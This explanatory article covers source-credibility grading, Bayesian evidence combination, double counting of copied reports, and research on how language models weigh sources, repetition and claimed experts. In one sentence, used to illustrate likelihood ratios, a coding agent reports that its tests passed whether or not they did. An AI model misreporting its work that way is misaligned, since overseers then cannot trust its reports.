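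Samet's captains had separated E1 and A5 far more than the later readers did, putting them at 0.75 and 0.38. One possible reason is that the captains were judging a concrete event, an attack on a camp, while the later readers saw only codes. The captains also read a 1 as "confirmed by other sources", while the later experiments labelled it "completely credible", which gives the rater's verdict without the reason. Readers may be more willing to overlook a bad source when they know that other sources support the claim than when they have only the rater's word for it.

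Readers without formal codes also use both the source and the content. *Factors Associated with Information Credibility Perceptions* (Ou and Ho, 2024) combined 85 studies with 37,616 participants. People's belief in a message correlated at 0.47 with the quality of its argument and at 0.42 with the credibility of its source. How easy the message was to read came next, at 0.33, ahead of the source's expertise, at 0.26. The number of sources or endorsements correlated at only 0.13, although the Admiralty Code reserves its best number for claims that other sources confirm. Endorsements such as likes are much weaker evidence than independent reports, so readers may have been right to give them little weight.

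These correlations probably overstate how much the source and the argument influence belief. Ou and Ho found that both correlations were stronger in surveys than in experiments. In a survey, a person who likes an article may rate the author, the argument and the conclusion highly, much as an Army officer might write B2 to record one overall impression. The balance between source and argument also varied with the subject. The correlation for source credibility was 0.64 in studies of health information and 0.24 in studies of science, but those figures come from only three and two studies respectively.

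Knowing more about the subject had almost no overall relationship with belief, at 0.06. Knowledge may still be useful, because a well-informed reader should believe true messages more and false ones less, and the two effects can cancel out in an average. The studies measured whether people believed a message, so the combined figures don't separate good judgment from a general tendency to accept or reject what one reads.

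### Are readers less consistent when the grades conflict?

An A5 or an E1 gives a reader two opposing signals, which seems likely to make the reader's judgment less consistent. In 2023, Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu reported evidence of this from small groups of intelligence analysts, who judged the probability that information with a given code was accurate and later judged the same codes again. Their two answers differed more for A5 and E1 than for A1 and E5.

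The researchers who ran the larger experiments suspected that the scoring method had produced this result. The 2023 score, standardised absolute error, standardised the gap between a reader's first and second answers. It tends to be lower when the average of the two answers is near either end of the scale. Readers give A1 very high probabilities and E5 very low ones, so the score would make them look more consistent on those codes than on others, even if they were not.

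The replacement, maximum absolute normalised error, instead gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. It is the gap between two answers divided by either the higher answer or the distance from the lower answer to 100, whichever is smaller. Two identical answers score 0. A reader who moves from 50 to 54 has an error of 0.08, because 4 is 8% of the distance from 50 to 100. A reader who moves from 92 to 96 has an error of 0.50, about six times as large, because 4 is half the distance from 92 to 100.

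With this score, the analysts in the larger experiment were least consistent on A1 and E5, where the grades agreed. They did better on A5 and E1, and best on codes whose grades were two steps apart, such as A3. The non-experts were also more consistent on the two-step codes than on A5 and E1, but their other differences were not statistically significant. (An abstract of the same two experiments reports instead that readers were more consistent when the grades matched, so the conclusion has changed with the analysis.)

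The researchers then applied the new score to the 2023 data, which came from 57 people in two experiments. The average error was 0.30 for the matching codes (A1, C3 and E5), 0.23 for A5 and E1, and 0.20 for the four codes whose grades were two steps apart. Again, conflict between the grades did not seem to be the main cause of inconsistency.

But the error differed sharply among the matching codes. C3 had an error of only 0.16, so A1 and E5 must have averaged about 0.37 for the three codes to average 0.30. The grades in C3 agree just as well as those in A1, so agreement cannot explain the high error on A1 and E5. Readers put those two codes near the ends of the scale, where the new score penalizes small changes.

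A fairer test compares codes that readers place near the middle of the scale. C3 falls there because both of its grades are middling, and A5 and E1 fall there because their grades conflict. The errors were 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. This weakly supports the original idea that conflicting grades make readers less consistent, but the researchers call the evidence inconclusive. Settling the question would take a large experiment with codes chosen so that readers' average answers were equally far from the ends of the scale.

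A consistent reader may still be wrong. Samet and the later researchers gave readers codes for imaginary reports, so no one could check the answers against the facts. The researchers could measure how much weight readers put on each grade, but not whether that weight was right.

### When readers know how often a source is right

Experimenters can test whether people give a source the right weight by fixing how often the source tells the truth. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, did this with a learning game. On each turn, a participant chose between two options that paid rewards at different, unknown rates. A computerised informant, which sometimes lied, then reported whether the choice had earned a reward. The participant did not see the outcome directly.

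Each informant had a star rating. A three-star informant always told the truth, a two-star informant told the truth 75% of the time, and a one-star informant 50% of the time. The experimenters explained these rates in advance and quizzed participants on them, so nobody had to guess what a rating meant as a probability, which was the main difficulty Samet found.

A two-star informant is three times as likely to report a reward when there has been one (75%) as when there has not (25%), so its reports are useful but uncertain. A one-star informant is equally likely to report a reward in either case, so its reports contain no information and participants should ignore them.

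*Disinformation elicits learning biases* shows that participants adjusted to the ratings. They were more likely to repeat a choice after good news than after bad, and this difference grew with the informant's number of stars. But they also learned from the one-star informant, whose reports were random. In simulations based on their behaviour, this made their choices less accurate, especially for people who learned more from those reports. An earlier version of the experiment, with four informants instead of three, found no evidence that participants learned from the one that was right half the time, so people do not always make this mistake.

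One explanation is that participants did not fully believe the stated rates. The researchers compared them with two simulated learners that updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. One used the stated rates, and the other could use distorted rates for the informants that lied. Only the second learned from the one-star informant as the participants did. But a simpler model fitted most participants better than either. In that model, a person raises or lowers an option's value by a fixed amount after each report, and the amount is larger for a more credible informant.

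The participants also learned more from a report of a reward than from a report of no reward, at every level of credibility. In the earlier version, this bias appeared only with the less credible informants. People may find it easier to believe what they want to be true when the source is unreliable.

Participants also learned more from reports that were more likely to be true given what they had already seen of the option, even when the informants were equally credible. This is sensible up to a point, because a surprising report from an informant who sometimes lies is more likely to be a lie. But it can also protect a mistaken belief, because reports that contradict the belief will have less effect than reports that support it.

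A source's influence also depended on which source had come before it. Participants responded more strongly to the three-star informant when the previous report they saw on the same pair of options had come from a less credible informant. The three-star informant was always truthful, so its reports deserved the same weight each time, and none of the researchers' main models predicted the difference. In its editorial assessment of *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, the journal eLife called the evidence that people learn more from credible feedback compelling, but said further work was needed to confirm the role of disinformation.

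## Combining the two grades without counting evidence twice

Samet's captains had no rule for combining the letter and the number, so they combined them intuitively. Bayes' theorem is such a rule, and it gives how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a probability of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.

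### The rule and a worked example

Suppose an agent is writing a briefing on a company and receives a message that the company will close a factory. From what it already knows, the agent gives this a probability of 0.20. It then has two new pieces of evidence. A source has asserted the claim, and the claim has passed a content check, which tests the claim without using the source's identity. The rule is

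odds after = odds before × (*s*₁ / *s*₀) × (*c*₁ / *c*₀)

where *s*₁ is the probability that the source would assert the claim if it were true, and *s*₀ the probability that it would do so if the claim were false. The terms *c*₁ and *c*₀ are the same two probabilities for passing the check. Each fraction is a likelihood ratio.

The source is right 90% of the time whether the claim is true or false, so it asserts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Its likelihood ratio is 9, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 0.69. The check passes 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 2.67, which raises the odds to 6, a probability of 0.86. Applying the check first gives the same result.

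The same calculation works for worse sources and for a failed check:

| How often the source is right | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the report | If the check then passes | If the check then fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

A source that is right half the time asserts false claims as often as true ones, so its report leaves the probability at 0.20. If a source is right only 20% of the time, its assertion is evidence that the claim is false. This holds only for yes-or-no claims. If the source had named one of ten equally likely factories, being right 20% of the time would beat a random guess, and its report would double that factory's chance from 0.10 to 0.20.

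The rule has no fixed weights for the two grades. Here the source matters more than the check because 9 is larger than 2.67, but a stricter check could easily reverse that. The captains' habit of giving the number about three times the weight of the letter would therefore be right for only some pairs of sources and checks.

### What the grades have to measure

A source's track record is usually the share of its past reports that proved true. That share depends partly on how often such claims are true anyway, so it can't be converted directly into a likelihood ratio. If a coding agent always reports that its program passed the tests, and 90% of its programs do pass, its record is 90%. But it would have sent the same report about a failure, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A letter grade based on that record would greatly overstate how much evidence the next report provides.

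Analysts make a similar mistake with content checks when they ignore how often false claims would pass. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally's *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis* repeats an example about krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. Krypton may suggest a nuclear enrichment programme, but oil companies also use it to test pipelines for leaks. If krypton would turn up in 90% of countries with a programme and 60% of oil producers without one, its likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and finding it should raise the estimated probability of a programme from 0.20 to 0.27.

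The rule also needs a number grade that measures only how well the claim fits the other evidence. If the number gives the overall chance that the claim is true, it already includes the prior probability and the source's record, so multiplying by them again would count them twice.

### The independence assumption

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios assumes that the source's report and the check are independent given whether the claim is true. Among true claims, the ones the source asserts must pass the check as often as the rest, and the same must hold among false claims. The correlation that honest grading produces across a whole file does not violate this assumption, because the report and the check can be independent within each group and still be correlated overall.

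A careful liar breaks this assumption by choosing lies that sound plausible. Suppose that 80% of this source's false claims pass the check, instead of the usual 30%. True claims pass at the same rate, so passing is not evidence that a claim is true, and the probability should stay at 0.69 instead of rising to 0.86. The assumption also fails if the check is a web search that finds the same page the source read, because an error on that page would affect both the claim and the check.

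The agent can also count evidence twice when it sets the prior. If it arrived at 0.20 by reading its file on the company, and then checks the claim against the same file, it counts the file twice. It can use the file for the prior or for the check, but not both.

### The same source counted twice

Suppose a rater knows who sent the claim and, before any check, marks it "probably true" because the source is good. The rater's private estimate is 0.69. A reader sees a good letter for the source beside a good number for the claim and applies the source's likelihood ratio of 9 again. The odds rise from 2.25 to 20.25, which is a probability of 0.95.

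The probability rises from 0.69 to 0.95 without any new evidence. An agent that relies on the higher figure would expect 5 in 100 such claims to be false, when 31 in 100 are. Its expected Brier score would worsen from 0.21 to 0.28, even though the source is good and the rater judged it correctly.

A second agent that repeats the first one's claim has the same effect if the reader treats the repetition as confirmation. In the factory example, an independent second source with the same record would justify 0.95, while a copy justifies 0.69. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), Bara proves that no rule can get both cases right using only the reports and the sources' accuracy. (The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many.) The two messages look the same in both cases, so the rule must give the same answer. An agent that chose the midpoint, 0.82, would be off by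 0.13 either way.

Similarity in wording is a poor guide to whether one report was copied from another. Two honest observers of the same event may describe it in almost the same words, and a language model can rewrite one report in ten styles. Bara tested a filter that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations. Changing how the reports were written changed the average number of groups by 1.4, but a fourfold change in the number of original documents changed it by only 0.04.

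### Reports that are partly copies

Counting every source or document exactly once is also wrong, because a second reading can correct mistakes in the first. The gain has a limit, since no number of readings can correct an error in the document itself. For numerical estimates with errors of equal size, Bara shows that *m* reports are worth

*m* / [1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)]

independent reports, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If *ρ* is 0, all *m* count in full. If it is 1, they are worth one report.

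Bara tested this on a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. A program combined the estimates into ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. When the program treated the estimates as independent, its ranges contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one reading of a memo, but only 26% with 32 readings of the same memo. With 16 readings, each of a different memo, the rate was 93%, so the number of reports alone did not cause the drop.

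The model also tended to misread a memo in the same way each time. Combining this shared error with the memos' own errors gives a *ρ* of about 0.81 by Bara's estimates, so 32 readings were worth about 1.2 independent reports. A developer who sends one document to many copies of the same model should expect about as little independent evidence.

When a source's reliability is uncertain, separate observations from it also count for less than they would under the simple rule. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the correction in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. If an agent knows that a source is right exactly 90% of the time, two separate observations multiply the odds by 81. If the 90% is only an estimate, based on the source getting eight out of eight test questions right, two observations multiply the odds by 45, because a source that is worse than it seemed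 would make both of them doubtful. This lowers the result in the factory example from 0.95 to 0.92.

### Subjective logic

A probability of 0.90 is the same number whether it comes from eight tests or eight hundred. Subjective logic, which Jøsang and others have applied to intelligence work, records the difference. An opinion in this logic has degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1, and a base rate to use where evidence is lacking. The expected probability is the belief plus the product of the base rate and the uncertainty.

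A common way to turn a record of *r* right and *s* wrong answers into an opinion is to divide *r*, *s* and 2 by *r* + *s* + 2, which gives the belief, disbelief and uncertainty respectively. Eight right answers out of eight give a belief of 0.8, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.2. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.90. A source with no record (F) has an uncertainty of 1, while a known fabricator (E) has high disbelief, so the system distinguishes the two grades, which many of Samet's captains did not.

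The reader discounts a source's claim by the reader's trust in that source. The standard operation multiplies the source's belief and disbelief by the reader's belief in the source, and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. If the source with eight right answers asserts the factory closure with full confidence, the reader's opinion has a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With the claim's base rate of 0.20, the expected probability is 0.84.

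Bayes' theorem gave 0.69 for a source with the same 90% accuracy. The difference can be explained with a source that knows the answer 80% of the time and otherwise flips a coin, which makes it right 90% of the time. When this source asserts something unlikely, the chance that it was flipping a coin rises from 20% to 38%. Bayes' theorem accounts for this rise, but the discounting operation leaves the chance at 20%. The two methods agree when the claim starts at a probability of 0.50, but discounting gives surprising claims too high a probability.

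Discounting can also go badly wrong with poor sources. A source with 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones is no better than chance, but it gets a belief of 0.49, and discounting then raises the factory claim from 0.20 to 0.59. A developer can avoid this by defining trust as how often the source knows the answer, instead of how often it is right. A distrusted source's claim then has no effect, which is safer than believing it, though the agent can no longer treat a claim from a usually wrong source as evidence that the claim is false.

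Subjective logic does not prevent double counting either. Its usual operation for merging two opinions assumes that they rest on independent evidence, so a copy of the factory report would raise 0.84 to 0.91. The main benefit of subjective logic is that conclusions based on thin evidence are visibly uncertain. Pope and colleagues use it for this reason in a method for comparing rival explanations. They also keep weak evidence that analysts would normally discard, since several weak signs together can expose a deception in which the strong signs were faked.

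### A logic in which credibility leads

*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, by Benjamin Icard, objects that subjective logic uses credibility to adjust reliability, whereas officers do the opposite. It cites Samet's results and a study in which 55 officers on an intelligence course rated 40 messages. In that study, credibility accounted for 57% of the messages' rated quality, relevance for 19% and directness for 6%.

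Icard's own logic therefore begins with credibility. An officer ranks the possible states of the world from most to least plausible. The claim's number depends on how high in that ranking the claim fits the available evidence, and a 6 means no usable evidence exists. The officer then uses the source's letter to revise the claim's position, and can reach a single credibility score without stating any probabilities.

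The logic describes officers' habit of giving credibility more weight, but the habit does not show that they are right to do so. In the factory example, the source deserved more weight than the check. Like the codes themselves, the score also ranks claims without estimating how likely a closure is.

The order of the scores may also be unsuitable for an agent deciding what to believe. When Icard groups each scale into three levels, the resulting order of messages matches one worked out separately, which ranks an honest source's false message above a dishonest source's true one. That may be a reasonable judgment of how the sources behaved, but the agent needs the true message. Samet's captains, by contrast, gave E1 twice the probability of A5.

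### One number or two

Samet recommended a single probability, which is all a reader needs to decide about one claim. An agent choosing whether to put the factory closure in its briefing can compare 0.86 with the certainty the briefing requires, without working out what B2 means. A developer can also check the figure's calibration.

Suppose the agent learns that the source had been inventing its reports, so its assertion was not evidence for the claim. If the agent recorded the source's likelihood ratio of 9 separately, it can divide the odds of 6 by 9 and get 0.67, a probability of 0.40. If it recorded only the final probability of 0.86, it can't make this correction, because the same 0.86 could have come from a mediocre source, right 60% of the time, and a strict check with a likelihood ratio of 16. Removing that source would leave a probability of 0.80.

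A single number also hides double counting. If two agents each report 0.86, a third can't tell whether they shared a source or a check, or worked from separate evidence. Even if their evidence is separate, both figures include the original 0.20 prior, so treating each figure as new evidence counts that prior twice.

Using two grades only partly prevents evidence from being counted twice. Two reports marked B2 could both come from one web page, and the receiving agent could not tell this from the grades. The record has to identify the source and the evidence used to check the claim, and it should keep the prior separate from both. This makes each message longer, and the receiving agent may combine the parts badly.

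An agent can use both approaches, because the single probability is calculated from the separate entries. It can act on the 0.86 and keep the entries in case it needs to recalculate. Ordinary software can do the multiplication, which leaves the language model with the harder job of estimating the likelihood ratios. If an agent has room for only one figure and will never revisit the claim, the combined probability is the better choice.

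### Whether language models follow the rule

The best language models can apply the rule almost perfectly when the prompt gives every number in it. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models 2,976 small puzzles about a yes-or-no fact. In each puzzle, two sources each sent three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The reports from one source ranged from fully independent to identical. The prompt stated the prior, the reliability and the exact degree of dependence, so each puzzle had one correct probability.

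Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct answer in all but one or two of the puzzles. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports from the same source. When those reports were identical, it treated them as worth almost three reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna, another small model, stayed too close to the prior. Both small models ran with reasoning switched off, while the two accurate models reasoned before answering, so size may not fully explain the difference in accuracy.

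Shao and colleagues then told the models to count each source only once, using its earliest report. This is a common defence against double counting, but it discards good evidence when a source's reports are independent. When the reports were independent, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their error (mean squared distance from the correct probability) rose from almost zero to 0.044. Haiku 5.5's error rose by 0.030. When the reports were identical, the instruction lowered Haiku 5.5's error by 0.030 and made no difference to the other two models, which were already accurate. A developer should test such an instruction on the model that will use it.

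Agents seldom know the exact degree of dependence. In a smaller set of 998 puzzles, the researchers replaced it with a verbal description and withheld some of the other figures. With full information, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had both matched the correct answer in all 998. After the change, Opus 5.5 matched it in 319 and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Part of this drop was unavoidable, since the models no longer had enough information to calculate the exact answer.

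Developers can train small models to tell copies from new observations. Huang and colleagues trained two models of about four billion parameters on evidence problems in which each report came with a note of its origin. After ordinary training on the correct probabilities, eight reports that only repeated earlier evidence changed the models' odds by a factor of nearly three on average, enough to move a probability of 0.69 to about 0.86 or 0.45. A second form of training also penalised the models for changing their answers after a copy and for responding to new evidence by the wrong amount. This reduced the drift by about 90%, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the models still responded to new observations.

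However, the notes of origin must be right. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, changed how the evidence was grouped without changing its content. Wrongly splitting records that belonged together raised their influence on the models' decisions by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging separate records lowered their influence by 9 to 32 points.

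Groups of agents may default to averaging their beliefs. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues had networks of 12 and 23 agents identify a film from descriptive tags over 15 rounds. Each agent received its own tags and saw its neighbours' beliefs. A simple model closely predicted the agents' beliefs. In it, each agent applies Bayes' theorem to its own evidence, then takes an equally weighted average of its own and its neighbours' beliefs on a logarithmic scale.

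Averaging two beliefs of 0.69 gives 0.69. That is correct if one agent copied the other, but too low if they had independent evidence, which would justify 0.95. Equal weights also ignore reliability, though the agents in the experiment had no reason to trust some neighbours more than others.

Studies that rely less on stated numbers find larger departures from Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on verbal and numerical problems and concluded that they generally violate the rule when updating their beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran and colleagues, 2025) found that larger and more capable models were more consistent with the rule, which fits the results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

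A model can also identify the more reliable source and still not use that information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, showed 13 models two conflicting reports from sources with different records, then swapped the records. If nothing else favoured either report, a reader following Bayes' theorem would switch sides every time. GPT-6 Sol did, and its choices shifted by 100 percentage points. The shift was 33 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and 0 for Qwen3.8-27B. All four had identified the more reliable source at least 98% of the time.

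Whether reports rested on independent evidence changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. GPT-6 Sol may still have taken independence into account, because a choice between two answers can't show a change in confidence that is too small to reverse that choice. An experimenter could detect such a change by asking for probabilities.

Asking a model to rate the source first helps somewhat. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, numerical claims attributed to real news sites. How much the models revised their answers barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When the models first had to rate each site, the correlation with actual reliability rose to 0.09, and the correlation with the models' own ratings reached 0.46. Prompting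 the models to weigh their prior beliefs against new evidence in proportion to the source's reliability also made them more sensitive to sources, but they then revised their answers too much overall and more often abandoned correct ones.

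## How language models favour some sources over others

In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, a news site's reliability had almost no effect on how much models revised their answers. But when researchers keep the content the same and change only the name of its source, models consistently favour some sources over others.

### Invented sources with equally plausible claims

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, asked 13 models to choose between two tables about a fictional person, building, organisation or other thing. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. They were attributed to fictional government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users, so a model could not recall anything about the sources. Each model saw all 7,440 pairs in both orders, so a habit of picking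 the first option would cancel out.

The researchers measured how much the labels changed the probability a model gave to an answer. Suppose a model gives each of two dates a 50% chance when neither has a source. If it gives the first date 60% when an agency supports that date and a newspaper supports the second, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one marked as having none. When both claims had sources, 11 of the 13 preferred agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. An individual's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

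The Admiralty Code would give every one of these sources an F, because none had a record. Relying on the type of source instead is reasonable, and people do the same with an unfamiliar government office. The agencies had an advantage over the newspapers, because the researchers matched each agency to the subject. For example, a civil registry supplied facts about a person, while the newspapers had general names such as "Herald". A registry has direct access to dates of birth, so the models may have responded partly to that access rather than to a general trust in government.

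Nothing in the tables could settle which of the two answers was right, but most models chose one even when they could reply that the question had no answer. When the researchers asked models which source was more credible, the models usually stated stronger preferences than they had acted on. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the opposite of the one the model had acted on. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's account of which sources it trusts.

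### When a preference is an error

Favouring a source is a bias only where the preference exceeds what the source's record supports. Suppose agencies are right about such details 90% of the time and social media users 60%, and their errors are independent. An agency and a user disagree, and one of them must be right. The odds in favour of the agency are

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6) = 6,

which is a probability of 0.86. A model that gives the agency's answer a probability of 0.86 is using the label correctly, and a model that gives it 0.99 is biased towards the agency. A model can also make too little use of a label. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, preferred government agencies to social media users by only 3.4 points on average, which would be far too little if the agencies' record were this good.

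Schuster and colleagues could not apply this test, because fictional sources have no records. They argue that no single ranking of sources is right in every context. Special interests can capture an institution, and people whom institutions ignore may know more about some matters than officials do.

### How repetition overturns the ranking

Repetition is easier to judge, because a copy adds no evidence, however reliable its source has been. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting claims from a government agency and a social media user. When the user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the user's claim, and their preference shifted by 30 points on average.

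The researchers also tried two different users who agreed with each other. When each user had a separate copy of the table, the preference moved by 34 points and every model favoured the users. When one table named both users as its sources, the preference moved by only 6 points and the models still favoured the agency. The evidence was the same in both cases, so the models were mostly responding to how often the text appeared.

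With the records assumed above, a second independent user who disagrees with the agency should lower the probability that the agency is right from 0.86 to 0.80, and it would take six such users to bring it below 0.5. An agent that finds the same post on two websites could therefore prefer it to an official record without good reason.

Telling models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with a repeated table as without one was more effective. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government and social media disagreed, although neither type of source had appeared in the training. Ordinary software can remove exact copies before a model sees them, but not reworded ones.

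### Real outlets and journals

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small models from six providers, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In one experiment, models were given two news stories with the same meaning, attributed to different outlets, and had to choose the one with higher journalistic standards. The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on how to rank the outlets. These preferences were not necessarily biased, because the stories were equivalent and an outlet's reputation was the only useful information about its standards.

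Some of the preferences also varied sensibly with the subject, which a single Admiralty letter could not record. Models choosing papers for a seminar picked one labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% when it was computer vision. Models preferred the retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries.

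Other preferences depended on irrelevant details. Models reacted differently to an outlet's age than to its founding year, though both give the same information. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons under its full name but in 53% under its handle on X. An impostor with a similar name could benefit from this weakness.

Khan and colleagues then used real articles on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects coverage from the left, centre and right. For each event, a model chose one of three articles. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, and they chose right-leaning articles more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Telling models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes increased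 this preference.

More specific instructions worked better in another task. When GPT-4.1 Nano chose between sellers on Amazon, an instruction to prioritise price raised its choice of the cheapest offer from 48% to 70%. The tasks differ, but telling a model what to consider may work better than telling it what to ignore.

The AllSides experiment measured which article a model would select and did not test which claims it would treat as true. A reader might reasonably prefer an outlet that corrects its mistakes, even if the article in question is no more accurate than a competing one.

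### Agents that search and choose

Newer models have the same kind of preference when they search the web themselves. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or research papers. A separate model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each search result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list.

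Every model preferred some websites and avoided others in all three areas. All 12 preferred Walmart, for example, but only two preferred Target, a similar retailer.

These preferences often outweighed the user's requirements. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a source the model preferred and the better one from a source it avoided, the agent typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time when the sources were reversed, and 19% when the model had no clear preference about either source. The separate model judged items from their titles and short descriptions, so some of the "worse" items may have met the missing requirement after all, but that can't easily explain the gap between 2% and 68%.

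The researchers also swapped the labels on pairs of items that met the same requirements. In shopping, models chose the same item 19 to 65 percentage points more often under a label they preferred than under one they avoided. The difference was 9 to 21 points for research papers. It was smaller for accommodation in most models, and not always statistically significant.

Training can create such a preference. Song and colleagues trained three models to choose the better of two products, using invented shop names. In one version, one shop's label was on the better product in 80% of the examples. The models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, even when both products met the same requirements. The shop had a good record, but it was no longer relevant once the model could see that the products were equally suitable.

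The same method can remove an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54% to 63% of comparisons between equal products. After training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it in 50% to 52%.

Developers who cannot retrain a model can change the information it receives. Song and colleagues noticed that when a user specified a price and a product's description left it out, agents assumed that a preferred shop would be cheap. They tested three remedies on pairs of products that met the same requirements, so 50% would mean no preference. The table gives how often each model chose the product from the preferred source, first with no remedy and then with each remedy on its own:

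| Model | No remedy | Same price added to both products | Told that the web address has no relation to price | Told that the other retailer is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

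When an agent can't see a price, a shop's reputation for low prices is legitimate evidence about it, so part of the original preference may have been justified. That justification disappears when both products show the same price, but Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred source 94% of the time, while Tulu 3 8B dropped to 59%.

Telling the models that the web address was irrelevant to price had almost no effect, much like the instruction not to favour any news outlet. Telling them that the other retailer was usually cheap reduced the preference in all five models. But this replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and the developer has to know in advance which source the model avoids.

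### Answers attributed to human experts

Models also give an answer more weight when told it came from human experts. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, reasoning and moral judgment. They sometimes added to the prompt that a group of up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. They made this answer right half the time, whoever had supposedly given it.

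When nine experts gave a wrong answer, the models gave the same answer on 36.5% of the reading questions, 39.0% of the reasoning questions and 63.9% of the moral questions. When the wrong answer came from nine other language models, the rates were 16.0%, 15.5% and 38.7%, and they were about the same for nine friends. Without any advice, the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so the other language models added only about 5 points and the experts about 25.

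The models were wrong to follow experts who were right only half the time, but no single prompt showed this. A better question is whether real experts would deserve the weight the models gave these ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could measure how far a wrong answer shifted the model's probabilities on the reading questions. Nine experts multiplied the odds in favour of their answer by about 2,900, nine other language models by about 40 and nine friends by about 10.

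By the rule for combining evidence, a factor of 2,900 is correct for nine independent experts who are each right 71% of the time, and a factor of 40 is correct for nine independent models that are each right 60% of the time. Assuming 71% accuracy for experts is modest, though the prompt did not say that they had worked independently. The models in this experiment were right almost 90% of the time on the same questions, so Llama may have given other models too little weight. But models often share errors, so the correct factor may be much lower than it would be if their answers were independent.

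In a second experiment, one human and one language model disagreed. The models seldom changed their answers. When they did, they moved towards a human expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question, but towards a friend in only 28% to 40%.

Misleading context can also change answers that a model normally gets right. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%.

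However, models do not always favour humans. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms on 27 tasks. On average, every model rated the experts higher, by 5 to 31 points on a scale of 1 to 100. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Most of the models bet on the algorithm too often, even when the human had the better record.

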